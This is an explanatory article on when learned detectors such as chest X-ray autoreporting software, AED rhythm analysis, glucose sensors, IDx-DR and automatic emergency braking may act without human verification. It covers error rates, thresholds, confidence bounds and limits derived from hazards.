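# When a learned detector may act without a human check: acceptance criteria, error rates and staged autonomy

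## What it means for a detector to act without a human check

A learned perception module, or detector, is a component trained on data to turn sensor input, such as an X-ray image, a radar return or a heart signal, into a statement such as "no disease" or "pedestrian ahead". Some detectors advise a person, who then decides. Others directly trigger an action, such as braking a car, delivering a shock from a defibrillator or sending a patient a report. Engineers, doctors and regulators disagree about what a detector must show before it may act directly.

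ChestLink, chest X-ray software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has worked in both roles. It searches an X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality and writes a report if it finds none, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In pilot hospitals, these reports were preliminary and medical staff monitored them. After the software received its CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European Union rules, the same hospitals could let it write the final report. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* uses "final" to mean that no doctor takes part and that treatment decisions follow from what the software wrote. The switch can leave the image analysis unchanged, but it affects what happens when the software overlooks a tumour. While the software only advises, a radiologist can still catch the tumour. Once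 it writes the final report alone, the patient is sent home with a report that lists no abnormality.

### Where the person stands

Human involvement with a detector can take four forms. The strictest is human verification, in which a person checks the detector's output on a case before anyone acts on that case. British law requires this for X-rays. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that a human operator must be the final signatory of each report, which currently rules out ChestLink's autonomous mode in the United Kingdom.

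In a looser arrangement, a person can intervene but does not have to check each decision. A driver can override automatic braking, for example, but does not approve each detection. Nash and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, where the software would issue the "normal" report and a clinician could still ask for a radiologist's opinion. This helps only when the clinician has some reason to doubt the report, and a confident "normal" gives little reason for doubt. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of American workshops, that coordination between a system and its operator may add new sources of failure.

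People can also audit the software's decisions afterwards. For example, radiologists might read a random sample of the X-rays it has already reported as normal. The audit may come too late for a patient whose X-ray was misreported, but it can reveal a pattern of errors before it affects many others. Nash and colleagues suggest such audits because the usual quality control looks for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and so can't be done once radiologists stop reading the X-rays.

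Sometimes nobody checks the detector's decisions, even afterwards. A fully automatic defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm and delivers the shock within seconds, and nobody checks whether the decision was right unless someone later retrieves the recording. People then discover errors only through accidents and complaints. Nash and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

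A detector acts without a human check in all of these arrangements except human verification. Actual products combine them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes software from a Berlin company that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads all the rest. People therefore verify only one of its two outputs, so a radiologist can catch a false alarm but not a miss. The company has added a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the detector in use and can override it or stop the system. The monitor tracks daily performance signals at each site and returns the site to full human reading when they leave set limits. In its press release, Vara calls this continuous human oversight, but no radiologist sees the cleared mammograms.

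Constantin also points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use. Results from one mode do not carry over easily to another. When a radiologist still reads the image, they can correct some of the detector's errors, so fewer errors may reach patients than if the detector acted alone.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Testing a detector on cases with known answers yields four counts. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts for a Danish test on 1,529 hospital X-rays. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the software was ChestLink. Two thoracic radiologists judged the X-rays without seeing the software's results, and a third settled disagreements.

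| | Abnormal, according to the radiologists | Normal, according to the radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Software does not call it clearly normal (alarm) | 1,090 hits | 309 false alarms |
| Software calls it clearly normal (no alarm) | 10 misses | 120 correct normals |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the detector reports, here 1,090 of 1,100, or 99.1%. The miss rate is the remaining 0.9%. Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the detector does not flag, here 120 of 429, or 28%, so the false-alarm rate is 72%. Each of the four rates is a share of its column total.

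The bottom row shows that the software called 130 X-rays clearly normal and was wrong about 10 of them, or one in thirteen. This is the proportion that matters to a patient holding a normal report. It is so much higher than the miss rate because 72% of these hospital X-rays were abnormal. Nash and colleagues note that the study defined abnormal broadly, counting even chronic changes and anatomical variants, so the ten misses need not all have been dangerous.

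The detector scores each case and reports a target when the score exceeds its operating threshold, so where an X-ray lands in the table depends on that threshold. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a hospital system that scores each finding from 1 to 100, with the threshold fixed at 50 by the manufacturer. In practice, no threshold avoids all errors, because the scores of diseased and healthy patients overlap. A faint tumour may score 35 and a harmless scar 65. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the tumour also flags more scars, and raising it enough to exclude the scar misses more tumours. Reducing both errors together requires a detector whose scores for the two groups overlap less.

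Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss many more cases. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, a detector for fluid around the lungs found 74% of cases at a specificity of 97% when it reported every score of 6 or more. With the threshold at 7, it found 49% at a specificity of 99%. At the higher threshold, it missed another quarter of all patients with fluid and raised two fewer false alarms per hundred patients without it. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports results for another tool at three settings. When the tool missed 0.1% of the X-rays with notable findings, it correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. When it missed 1%, it cleared 47.1%, but when it missed 2%, it cleared only 52.7%. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, since almost any detector can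 reach a low miss rate by raising more alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity and specificity leave out how common the target is. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 95%, and let one case in 1,000 contain a target. Among 100,000 cases there are 100 targets, of which the detector reports 99. There are also 99,900 cases without a target, and 5% of them, 4,995, set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

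99 / (99 + 4,995) = 1.9%,

or about one in fifty. Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because it would add one true alarm to more than 5,000. Even to make half the alarms real, the specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%.

The same detector is very reliable when it raises no alarm. It is wrong in one of 94,906 such cases. So an action taken when there is no alarm, such as sending out a normal report, can be safe even if nobody should act directly on the detector's alarms.

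*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* evaluated a commercial tool, built for adults, on 958 children's X-rays. Nine of the X-rays showed a nodule, a small round spot on the lung. The tool found eight of the nine and raised 61 false alarms, so roughly one nodule alarm in nine was real.

### When to act

Whether a 2% chance of a target justifies action depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a target is present, given what the detector measured. Let C_FA be the cost of a wrong action and C_miss the cost of a wrong failure to act, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because it goes wrong only when there is no target. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

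(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_miss), and so

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

In breast screening, the action might be to send a mammogram to a radiologist, which takes a few minutes. If missing a cancer is 1,000 times worse than an unnecessary review, the software should send any mammogram with a probability of cancer above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A weapon that fires on vehicles its detector classes as hostile needs a much higher threshold. If destroying a civilian car is 99 times worse than letting a hostile vehicle through, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 99%. An alarm with a 2% chance of being real, like the one in the previous example, would therefore justify calling a radiologist but fall far short of justifying firing the weapon.

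These cost ratios are only illustrations, and agreeing on real ones is hard, partly because the people who suffer from false alarms are often not the people who suffer from misses. An appendix from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, combines the costs with the frequency of the target. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a curve, the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The best threshold lies where the slope of that curve equals

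[(1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm] / [prevalence × cost of a miss],

with prevalence meaning the share of cases that contain a target. A rarer target makes the required slope steeper, which corresponds to a higher threshold and fewer alarms. A hospital that moves a detector from its emergency ward to a screening clinic may therefore need a new threshold even if the software and the costs stay the same.

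The rule also assumes that p is an actual probability. A score of 50 out of 100 need not mean a 50% chance of disease. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for calibration, meaning that of all the statements a detector makes with probability p, a share p should be true. It also notes that acting and holding back are rarely the only choices. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and move closer until its camera gets a better view.

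### What learning changes

Conventional safety components, such as smoke alarms, also have thresholds, misses and false alarms, but they come with a written description of what they must do, and engineers can verify them against it. For a learned component, according to the National Academies, the specification is the set of training examples. Nobody can collect an example of every image a camera might take, so this specification always has gaps. Engineers have to assume that an input between known examples will get an answer between the known answers. Nobody knows how to define "there is a car in the image" in terms of pixels, either. Mathematical proof can establish some narrow properties, for instance that very small changes to an image don't change the output, but the methods don't extend to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

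A detector's behaviour depends on its training data, including features that nobody meant to teach it. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones. A medical detector trained on patients at a university hospital may do worse on military veterans or patients at a rural hospital, among whom conditions that were rare in the training data are common.

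Errors can therefore cluster, and an average hides this. Suppose a car's detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 25% in fog, and 2% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. Its overall miss rate is just under 1%. A tester who thinks of fog will find the problem by measuring foggy encounters separately. The National Academies recommend roughly this approach, dividing the intended use into scenarios and then setting data requirements and accuracy targets for each.

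It is difficult to guard against conditions that nobody listed. A second learned component can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it also makes errors, and it may miss inputs that are new in a way that never varied in the training data. Its measured accuracy holds only if the unfamiliar inputs in the test resemble those the system will meet in use, which nobody can check beforehand. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

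Written requirements exist for the systems around these components, but they go out of date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers who work on perception for vehicles. Retraining and new sensors kept changing what the software did, while documents and acceptance tests lagged behind. The interviews are too few, and too concentrated in the Swedish car industry, to establish how common this is, but they give reason to doubt that more careful paperwork at the start would solve the problem.

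There is no complete specification for a radiologist either, but hospitals have long experience of how radiologists err, whereas a new detector may fail on an X-ray that no radiologist would find difficult.

### What a test result rests on

Each count in the two-by-two table depends on a reference standard, the source of truth against which testers score the detector. In the Danish test this was the panel of radiologists. If the panel had overlooked a tumour, the table would show a false alarm if the software flagged it and a correct normal if the software missed it too. In the study of fluid around the lungs, radiologists' written reports identified only 88% of the cases, so a test that took such reports as the truth would have counted the other 12% as healthy. Vasilev and colleagues, who reviewed eleven studies of chest X-ray software, attribute part of the disagreement between the results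 to differences in reference standards.

A good test result can also be partly luck. The children's software found eight of nine nodules, but a detector that misses a third of all nodules would still find at least eight of nine about one time in seven. A confidence bound is the worst error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level, often 95%. A cautious regulator compares this bound, rather than the more favorable single estimate, with the permitted limit. The pooled sensitivity in the review by Vasilev and colleagues was 97.8%, with a 95% interval that reached down to 94.8%, so a miss rate of 5.2% was still compatible with the data. The interval for specificity ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. Even a tight bound accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so a bound computed from a test without fog doesn't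 apply to fog.

### Five views of what a detector must show

An acceptance criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a detector or its system must meet before the detector may act. Some people think fixed error-rate limits are enough, and would let a detector act once tests show that its misses and false alarms fall below them. Safety engineers often reply that the limits must depend on the harm the whole system can cause, so the same detector might be acceptable in a slow shuttle but not in a fast car. Many people, especially in medicine, require the detector to do at least as well as the person it replaces. Others are more distrustful and think testing alone can never justify relying on a learned detector, so they limit its authority and add an independent check that can overrule it. The most restrictive view is that a person must verify each case before the system acts, at least where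 a mistake could kill.

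## The view that fixed error-rate limits are enough

People who think fixed error-rate limits are enough believe it doesn't matter how a detector works, or whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained it on data. This view is most convincing where the task is narrow, experts can establish the right answer for each test case, and people already know the consequences of each kind of error. In such cases, a published limit gives manufacturers a target and lets outsiders repeat the test. A regulator can also refuse a device that falls short without first finding out why.

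### The goals for defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device kept in many stations and offices. A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal to determine whether a shock could help. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver and pump no blood, and a shock may restore the beat. A shock may also help in rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which the chambers beat too fast to pump enough. A shock does nothing in asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity.

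In 1997, the American Heart Association published performance goals for the shock decisions of automated external defibrillators (AEDs). *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters* (Krasteva, Ménétré and colleagues, 2020) lists them. An AED should recognise more than 90% of ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of rapid ventricular tachycardia. It should withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that a shock can't help.

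The goals differ because the errors have different consequences. A patient in fibrillation needs a shock quickly. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 10–12% when nobody gives chest compressions. But a miss can still be corrected, because AEDs usually analyse the rhythm again every two minutes, and this makes a goal of 90% easier to accept than it may sound.

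Tachycardia is harder to classify, which may explain its lower goal. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, examined why AEDs had missed shockable rhythms in children. In some cases the heart may have been beating just below the device's cut-off of 150 beats a minute. In others, the doctors who judged the recordings had counted a fast rhythm that began in the upper chambers as shockable.

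A false alarm leads to a shock that can't help the patient, and Krasteva and colleagues note that the shock may make the rhythm worse. The strictest goal applies to people with a normal rhythm, such as someone who has only fainted.

False alarms also matter because most patients in cardiac arrest don't have a shockable rhythm. According to Krasteva and colleagues, 10–30% have one when help first arrives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are in fibrillation and the other 800 have asystole or another rhythm that a shock can't help. An AED that only just meets the goals gives 180 correct shocks and 40 wrong ones, so 18% of its shocks are wrong. If its specificity were 90%, it would give 80 wrong shocks, or 31% of the total.

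Menant and colleagues explain that testers compare the goals with the one-sided 90% lower confidence limit of the measured rate, rather than with the rate itself. An AED that recognised 92 of 100 fibrillations would have a lower limit of about 87%, so it would not have shown that it meets the 90% goal.

The association set no goals for some borderline rhythms, such as very faint fibrillation and slower ventricular tachycardia. This fits the view well, since a fixed limit makes little sense where experts don't agree on the right decision. The association kept its existing goals when it updated its defibrillation guidelines in 2005, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities AEDs*, and Lim and colleagues still used them in 2026.

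Outsiders can use the goals too. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reports a three-year follow-up of cardiac arrests. Researchers downloaded every rhythm and decision from the AEDs' memories, and a paramedic and a physician reviewed them independently. This check needs no access to the manufacturer's software. A regulator can also refuse approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used its *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) to order manufacturers to apply for approval before sale.

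FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)* distinguishes fully automated models, which deliver the shock without user action, from semi-automated ones, which prompt the user to press a button. The button lets the rescuer make sure that nobody is touching the patient, but it rarely provides a check on the device's diagnosis, because a passer-by who can't read a heart trace has no way to verify it. Usually, then, no human checks the rhythm analysis of either kind, so it makes sense to hold both to the same goals.

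### How the goals work in the field

*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compares one AED model's performance in real emergencies with the goals. The data come from DEFI 2022, a study with the Paris Fire Brigade in which the manufacturer, Schiller Médical, took part. It covered 285 patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at its first analysis. Three emergency physicians read the recordings and judged what the right decision would have been.

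| Rhythm | Goal | Correct decisions | Rate | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | above 90% | 657 of 692 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| Asystole | above 95% | 617 of 619 | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | above 95% | 1,077 of 1,085 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Normal rhythm | above 99% | 16 of 16 | 100% | 100% |

The results in the first three rows are strong. The last row is much weaker because it includes only 16 analyses from 12 patients. Its lower limit is 100% apparently because all 16 results were identical, leaving no variation. An exact calculation that treats the analyses as independent gives a lower limit of about 87%, so the study doesn't establish that the AED meets the 99% goal. Demonstrating such a low error rate takes far more cases, and few people in cardiac arrest have a normal rhythm.

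The figure for fibrillation combines results from two modes. In the standard mode, the rescuer stops chest compressions while the AED analyses the rhythm, and it recognised all 283 fibrillations. In the new mode, the AED analyses the rhythm during compressions and, if it detects possible fibrillation, prompts a short pause to confirm. This sequence recognised 374 of 409 (91.4%), but its lower limit was 88.7%, so the new mode's lower limit would not have cleared 90% on its own. The association's goals apply to signals without interference, so Didon and colleagues broke no rule by reporting a combined figure. Still, a buyer who cares mainly about the new mode would learn more from its separate result.

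The new mode also causes unnecessary pauses in compressions, which the goals don't limit. Of 271 patients whom the AED analysed during compressions, 76 had at least one pause for a suspected fibrillation that wasn't there. The median pause was ten seconds, during which no compressions were moving the patient's blood. Didon and colleagues accept these pauses because the new mode can deliver a needed shock up to a minute sooner. That seems a reasonable trade, but the four published percentages don't show whether the benefit of earlier shocks outweighs the harm from the pauses.

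Compressions produce electrical interference that overlaps with the heart's own signal. Lim and colleagues tested the effect on FDA-approved rhythm-analysis software. On clean recordings, it recognised all 41 cases of fibrillation and 30 of 31 cases of rapid tachycardia. When the researchers added interference from real resuscitations to the same patients' recordings, its sensitivity fell to 72% for fibrillation and 69% for tachycardia. Meeting the goals on clean signals therefore justifies shocks only if the device ensures that its signal is clean, which is why most AEDs tell the rescuer to stop compressions first.

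Lim and colleagues then trained a neural network to remove the interference before the approved software read the signal. With this filter, sensitivity for fibrillation recovered to 94%, but the software now correctly withheld the shock for only 98.8% of normal rhythms, just short of the required 99%. The fixed limit worked here because it ruled out a system that looked good on most measures.

The researchers next added another pass through a specialised filter and let the system abstain when the two passes led to different decisions. It abstained on 3.6% of cases and exceeded every goal on the rest, with a sensitivity of 97.5% for fibrillation. It abstained more often when a shock was needed, on 6.7% of fibrillations and 11.3% of rapid tachycardias. Counting these abstentions as misses would lower sensitivity for fibrillation to about 91%. That would be too strict, because the AED could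 analyse the next stretch of signal or ask for a pause, but excluding them is too lenient. The test also used interference of one fixed strength from only 40 recordings, and Lim and colleagues expect more abstentions in real emergencies.

### Whether learning changes the argument

Most evidence about the goals concerns conventional software. Didon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had developed many learned methods for analysing rhythms during compressions, but that they saw no evidence of AEDs using them. But the goals don't exclude learned detectors. Krasteva and colleagues trained a small neural network on heart recordings and tested it on 739 shockable and 5,921 non-shockable ones. Using five seconds of signal, its sensitivity was 99.6% and its specificity was 99.4%. Someone who thinks fixed limits are enough would ask why this network should have to meet requirements that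 a hand-written program doesn't.

The obvious objection is that Krasteva and colleagues left difficult recordings out of the test, excluding those with extreme interference, pacemaker impulses or a change of rhythm partway through. A learned detector may fail on such recordings in ways that are hard to foresee, although the compression results show that conventional software can also fail badly outside its test conditions.

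The patients in the test also matter. Menant and colleagues studied conventional AEDs on 1,600 recordings from children and had to use the adult goals because there were none for children. The AEDs recognised 71 of 73 clear fibrillations but only two of six rapid tachycardias. Six cases are too few to establish a miss rate, but they show the value of setting a goal for each rhythm instead of one for the overall average.

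### Limits for glucose sensors

A continuous glucose monitor estimates a person's blood sugar at short intervals and sends the readings to a phone or an insulin pump. Some pumps adjust the dose automatically, so a wrong reading can lead directly to a wrong dose. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) limits how far the readings may stray from laboratory measurements. It doesn't mention machine learning and applies to sensors with or without a learned component, but many of the questions about automatic action are the same in both cases.

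The rule divides readings into three bands, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Sensor reading | Minimum share close to the true value | Minimum share not far from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | more than 85% within 15 mg/dL | more than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | more than 70% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | more than 80% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% |

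Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also lie within 20% of the true value. For each of these limits, the manufacturer must show that the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound exceeds the stated percentage.

The limits allow many small errors but very few large ones. In the middle band, almost 30% of readings may be off by more than 15%, but fewer than 1% may be off by more than 40%. This makes sense if small errors make doses slightly imperfect while large ones put people in danger. The worst case is a sensor that reads high when blood sugar is low, because the pump may then add insulin and lower it further. In the clinical study, no reading may be above 180 when the true value is below 70, or below 70 when the true value is above 180. The rule sets no confidence bound for this requirement, so a manufacturer can meet it with a study in which the error happens not to occur.

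The FDA also limits errors in the direction of glucose change. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. The same limit applies in reverse. If the trend is wrong, a pump that acts on it could give the wrong dose even when the current reading is roughly right.

The bands are defined by the sensor's reading, not the true value, so they limit how often the sensor is wrong when it reports low blood sugar but don't directly limit how often it misses low blood sugar. The first rate is the one that matters for a pump, because the pump has only the reading to act on. But like the share of alarms that are real, that rate depends on how common low blood sugar was among the study participants. FDA partly deals with this by requiring a study that represents the intended users and covers the full measuring range.

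The rule also sets requirements other than error rates. Manufacturers must show that the sensor stays accurate for as long as people wear it, and that common foods and medicines don't interfere too much with its readings. They must check that ordinary users can operate it and that the sensors leaving the factory perform like the ones in the study. Even where regulators rely heavily on published numbers, they add conditions meant to ensure that the numbers hold in use.

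FDA also separates sensors by how their readings may be used. Its *Total Product Life Cycle*, a public database of devices and reported problems, lists sensors that may feed automated insulin dosing under product code QBJ and those that may not under QLG. With a QLG sensor, the user has to decide on the treatment and carry it out. Both codes fall under the same regulation, with the same accuracy limits, so those limits alone don't determine whether a sensor may drive a pump.

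Problem reports also suggest that lost data is a more common complaint than inaccurate data. From 2021 into 2026, FDA received about 1.6 million reports on sensors with the code that permits automated dosing. Some 637,000 of them mention a wireless communication problem, while the categories for incorrect, imprecise, high or low readings add up to at most 236,000. These reports can't give a failure rate, because they don't show how many people used the sensors without trouble. The great majority also list no symptoms. The rule sets no numerical limit on data loss and only forbids gaps that are "clinically significant" and would keep the connected device from doing its job.

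### The limits for an eye-disease detector

IDx-DR is a learned detector for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It is used in ordinary doctors' surgeries, where it analyses photographs of the eye and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease. In 2018, the FDA authorised it for use without a clinician to interpret the image or result, the first such authorisation for an AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine.

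*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the manufacturer-funded trial behind this decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin provided the reference standard, using photographs that covered much more of the retina. IDx-DR and the reading centre both produced usable results for 819 people. IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198 who had the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, and its specificity was 90.7% after a correction for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

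The paper describes these results as exceeding "superiority endpoints" of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The specificity result is convincing because its whole 95% interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, is above 82.5%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, which includes values well below 85%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 84% would find at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in nine.

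According to the methods section, the trial tested the null hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, which the researchers used to calculate how many patients they needed. Even when Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the detector was wrong about all 40 people without a completed reference reading, the interval for sensitivity began at 76.7%, still above 75%. So the trial gives good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than three quarters of cases, but weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%.

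The consequences of the detector's errors make the limits easier to defend than the percentages alone would. A miss rate near 13% would be alarming for an immediately fatal condition, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, and most of the misses were less urgent cases. By the reading centre's photographic standard, the detector caught 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. A false alarm leads to an examination by an eye specialist, who can correct the error before any treatment.

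### How the reference standard moves the result

In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a successor, LumineticsGo, which uses a cheaper handheld camera and only one picture of each eye. The software's sensitivity was 97.3% when the reading centre's experts judged the eyes from the same handheld pictures, and 79.6% when they used wide, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina. The software's answers were the same in both comparisons.

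The gap exists largely because the handheld camera captures a smaller area with less contrast. Experts who see only that picture miss the same damage that the software misses, and the wider photographs show it. Patients need to know whether their eyes are diseased, so the lower figure is more relevant. A 90% limit, for example, would mean very little unless it also specified the reference standard.

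The successor passed narrowly. Its trial again had to reject a sensitivity below 75%, and the lower confidence bound was 75.1%. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, although Abràmoff and colleagues argue that none of these needed immediate treatment. It also gave no diagnosis for some eyes because the images were too poor. If all the diseased eyes among them counted as misses, sensitivity would drop to 64.5%. That figure exaggerates the danger, because in practice these patients are referred to a specialist, but it again shows how much measured sensitivity depends on how abstentions are counted.

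Abràmoff and colleagues reasonably defend the lower sensitivity. Many poor and rural clinics can't afford the older system or find room for it. They calculate that if the new version reached at least 7% more patients, it would find more disease in total than the older one. A limit on sensitivity alone leaves out people who are never examined. But a patient who could have used the better camera gains nothing from the wider reach, and the trial did not measure whether more clinics would adopt the new system.

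### Pass-or-fail tests for emergency braking

The American standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, also sets fixed limits, but they are not error rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. Testers drive a car towards a dummy vehicle or pedestrian on a track at specified speeds, and the car must stop without touching it. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark. Two further tests check for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds braking of a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more.

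Track tests avoid some difficulties of measuring error rates. Observers can see whether the car hit the dummy, whereas measuring a miss rate in traffic would require finding every moment when the car should have braked. The tests also cover the whole chain from camera to brakes, so a detector that recognises a pedestrian half a second too late fails, even though a table of hits and misses might count the detection as correct.

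A pass is weak evidence of how often an automatic braking system errs. A car that brakes wrongly at one steel plate in ten would pass a single run nine times out of ten, and one that brakes for shadows under bridges could pass every time because the tests include no such bridge. The error rate matters because the system may run for thousands of hours between real emergencies. The rule as published gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the carmakers' main trade association asked a federal court to overturn the rule, which left this timetable open to change.

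### What justified the numbers

Critics can object that all these limits are conventions, and they are partly right. For defibrillators, it is easy to explain why the goal for normal rhythms is stricter than the one for tachycardia, but much harder to explain why the goal for fibrillation should be 90% and not 88% or 93%. The glucose rule also contains no explanation of its exact percentages. FDA developed that classification in response to an application for one product, the Dexcom G6, so the limits may partly reflect what that sensor could achieve.

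The history of the eye-disease limits is better known. According to the 2024 paper by Abràmoff and colleagues, the thresholds for clearance were 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, based on the judgements of experts from around the world in a Delphi process led by FDA. The researchers then allowed a margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity, so the trials tested against 75% and 77.5%. The earlier paper, however, gives the endpoints as 85% and 82.5%. The successor's sensitivity of 79.6% passes the test against 75%, but it is just below 80% and clearly below 85%. A reader who knows only that the device "met its endpoint" could easily believe that it had met a higher threshold than it did.

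A conventional limit can still be useful. If experts agree on it before the test, a manufacturer can't relax it after seeing the results, and different products must meet the same standard. Doctors may have good reasons for a limit even if they can't derive it to the nearest percentage point. This defence weakens as a device's task moves further from the one for which the experts chose the limit.

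In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads patients' text messages for signs of danger, such as heart problems or a mental health crisis. They used 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For use without a physician, they required sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%, a target based on the IDx-DR trial. No tool or combination of tools met it. The best balanced single tool reached about 59% on both measures, and the best balanced combination reached 69% sensitivity and 58% specificity.

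The target was useful for rejecting these tools, since software that misses so many dangerous messages is clearly unfit to work alone. But a pass would have been hard to interpret. Physicians found a hazard in 165 of the messages, so a tool with exactly 80% sensitivity would have missed 33 of them. Someone with early retinopathy can often wait until the next screening without losing their sight, but a person who writes about chest pain may not have that long.

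## The view that limits must be derived from the harm the system can cause

Safety engineers would object to the 80% target for software that reads patients' messages, because the researchers borrowed it from an eye test instead of working out what harm a missed message could cause. In the engineers' view, an error rate means little until someone has traced it to a hazard, a situation in which the system could hurt people. The acceptable rate then depends on how often the system relies on the detector, how bad the consequences of an error are, and what else could prevent them.

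### From a hazard to a permitted miss rate

Engineers begin by listing the hazards. For an automated car, these include failing to stop for a pedestrian and braking hard for no reason. For each hazard, they set a tolerable rate of harm T, such as a number of deaths per hour of driving. They then estimate n, the number of times per hour that a target is present and the system depends on the detector to find it, and h, the probability that a miss leads to the harm. If the detector's miss rate is m, the expected rate of harm is n × m × h. Keeping this at or below T requires

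m ≤ T / (n × h).

Measurement can help with n and h, but T is a judgement about how much risk people should accept. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking it from an existing system, from safety standards, or from the views of experts and users. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles that carmakers use, including that a new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces, that its makers should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and that it should add very little to the death rate people already face. These principles can lead to different values of T, and so to different limits on the miss rate for the same car.

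Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides for a symposium, uses human drivers as the benchmark. He puts the deaths they cause at 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, or about one in 1.8 million hours. In city traffic, at night or in bad weather, he assumes that a car makes 100 safety-critical decisions an hour, such as whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. The permitted miss rate per decision is then

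5.5 × 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or one in about 180 million. For a highway in daylight and good visibility, he assumes ten decisions an hour, which gives one in 18 million. Lala considers a miss rate between 0.01% and 0.1% excellent for most learned systems. Even at 0.01%, a detector would miss about 18,000 times too often for city traffic.

The division is correct, but the result depends on many assumptions, only some of which Lala states. He attributes the death rate to the American road safety agency without showing how it was converted to a per-hour rate. At an average speed of 40 miles an hour, it would equal about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which is plausible for American roads, but this figure depends on the assumed speed. He also uses the same death rate for clear highways and for city streets at night.

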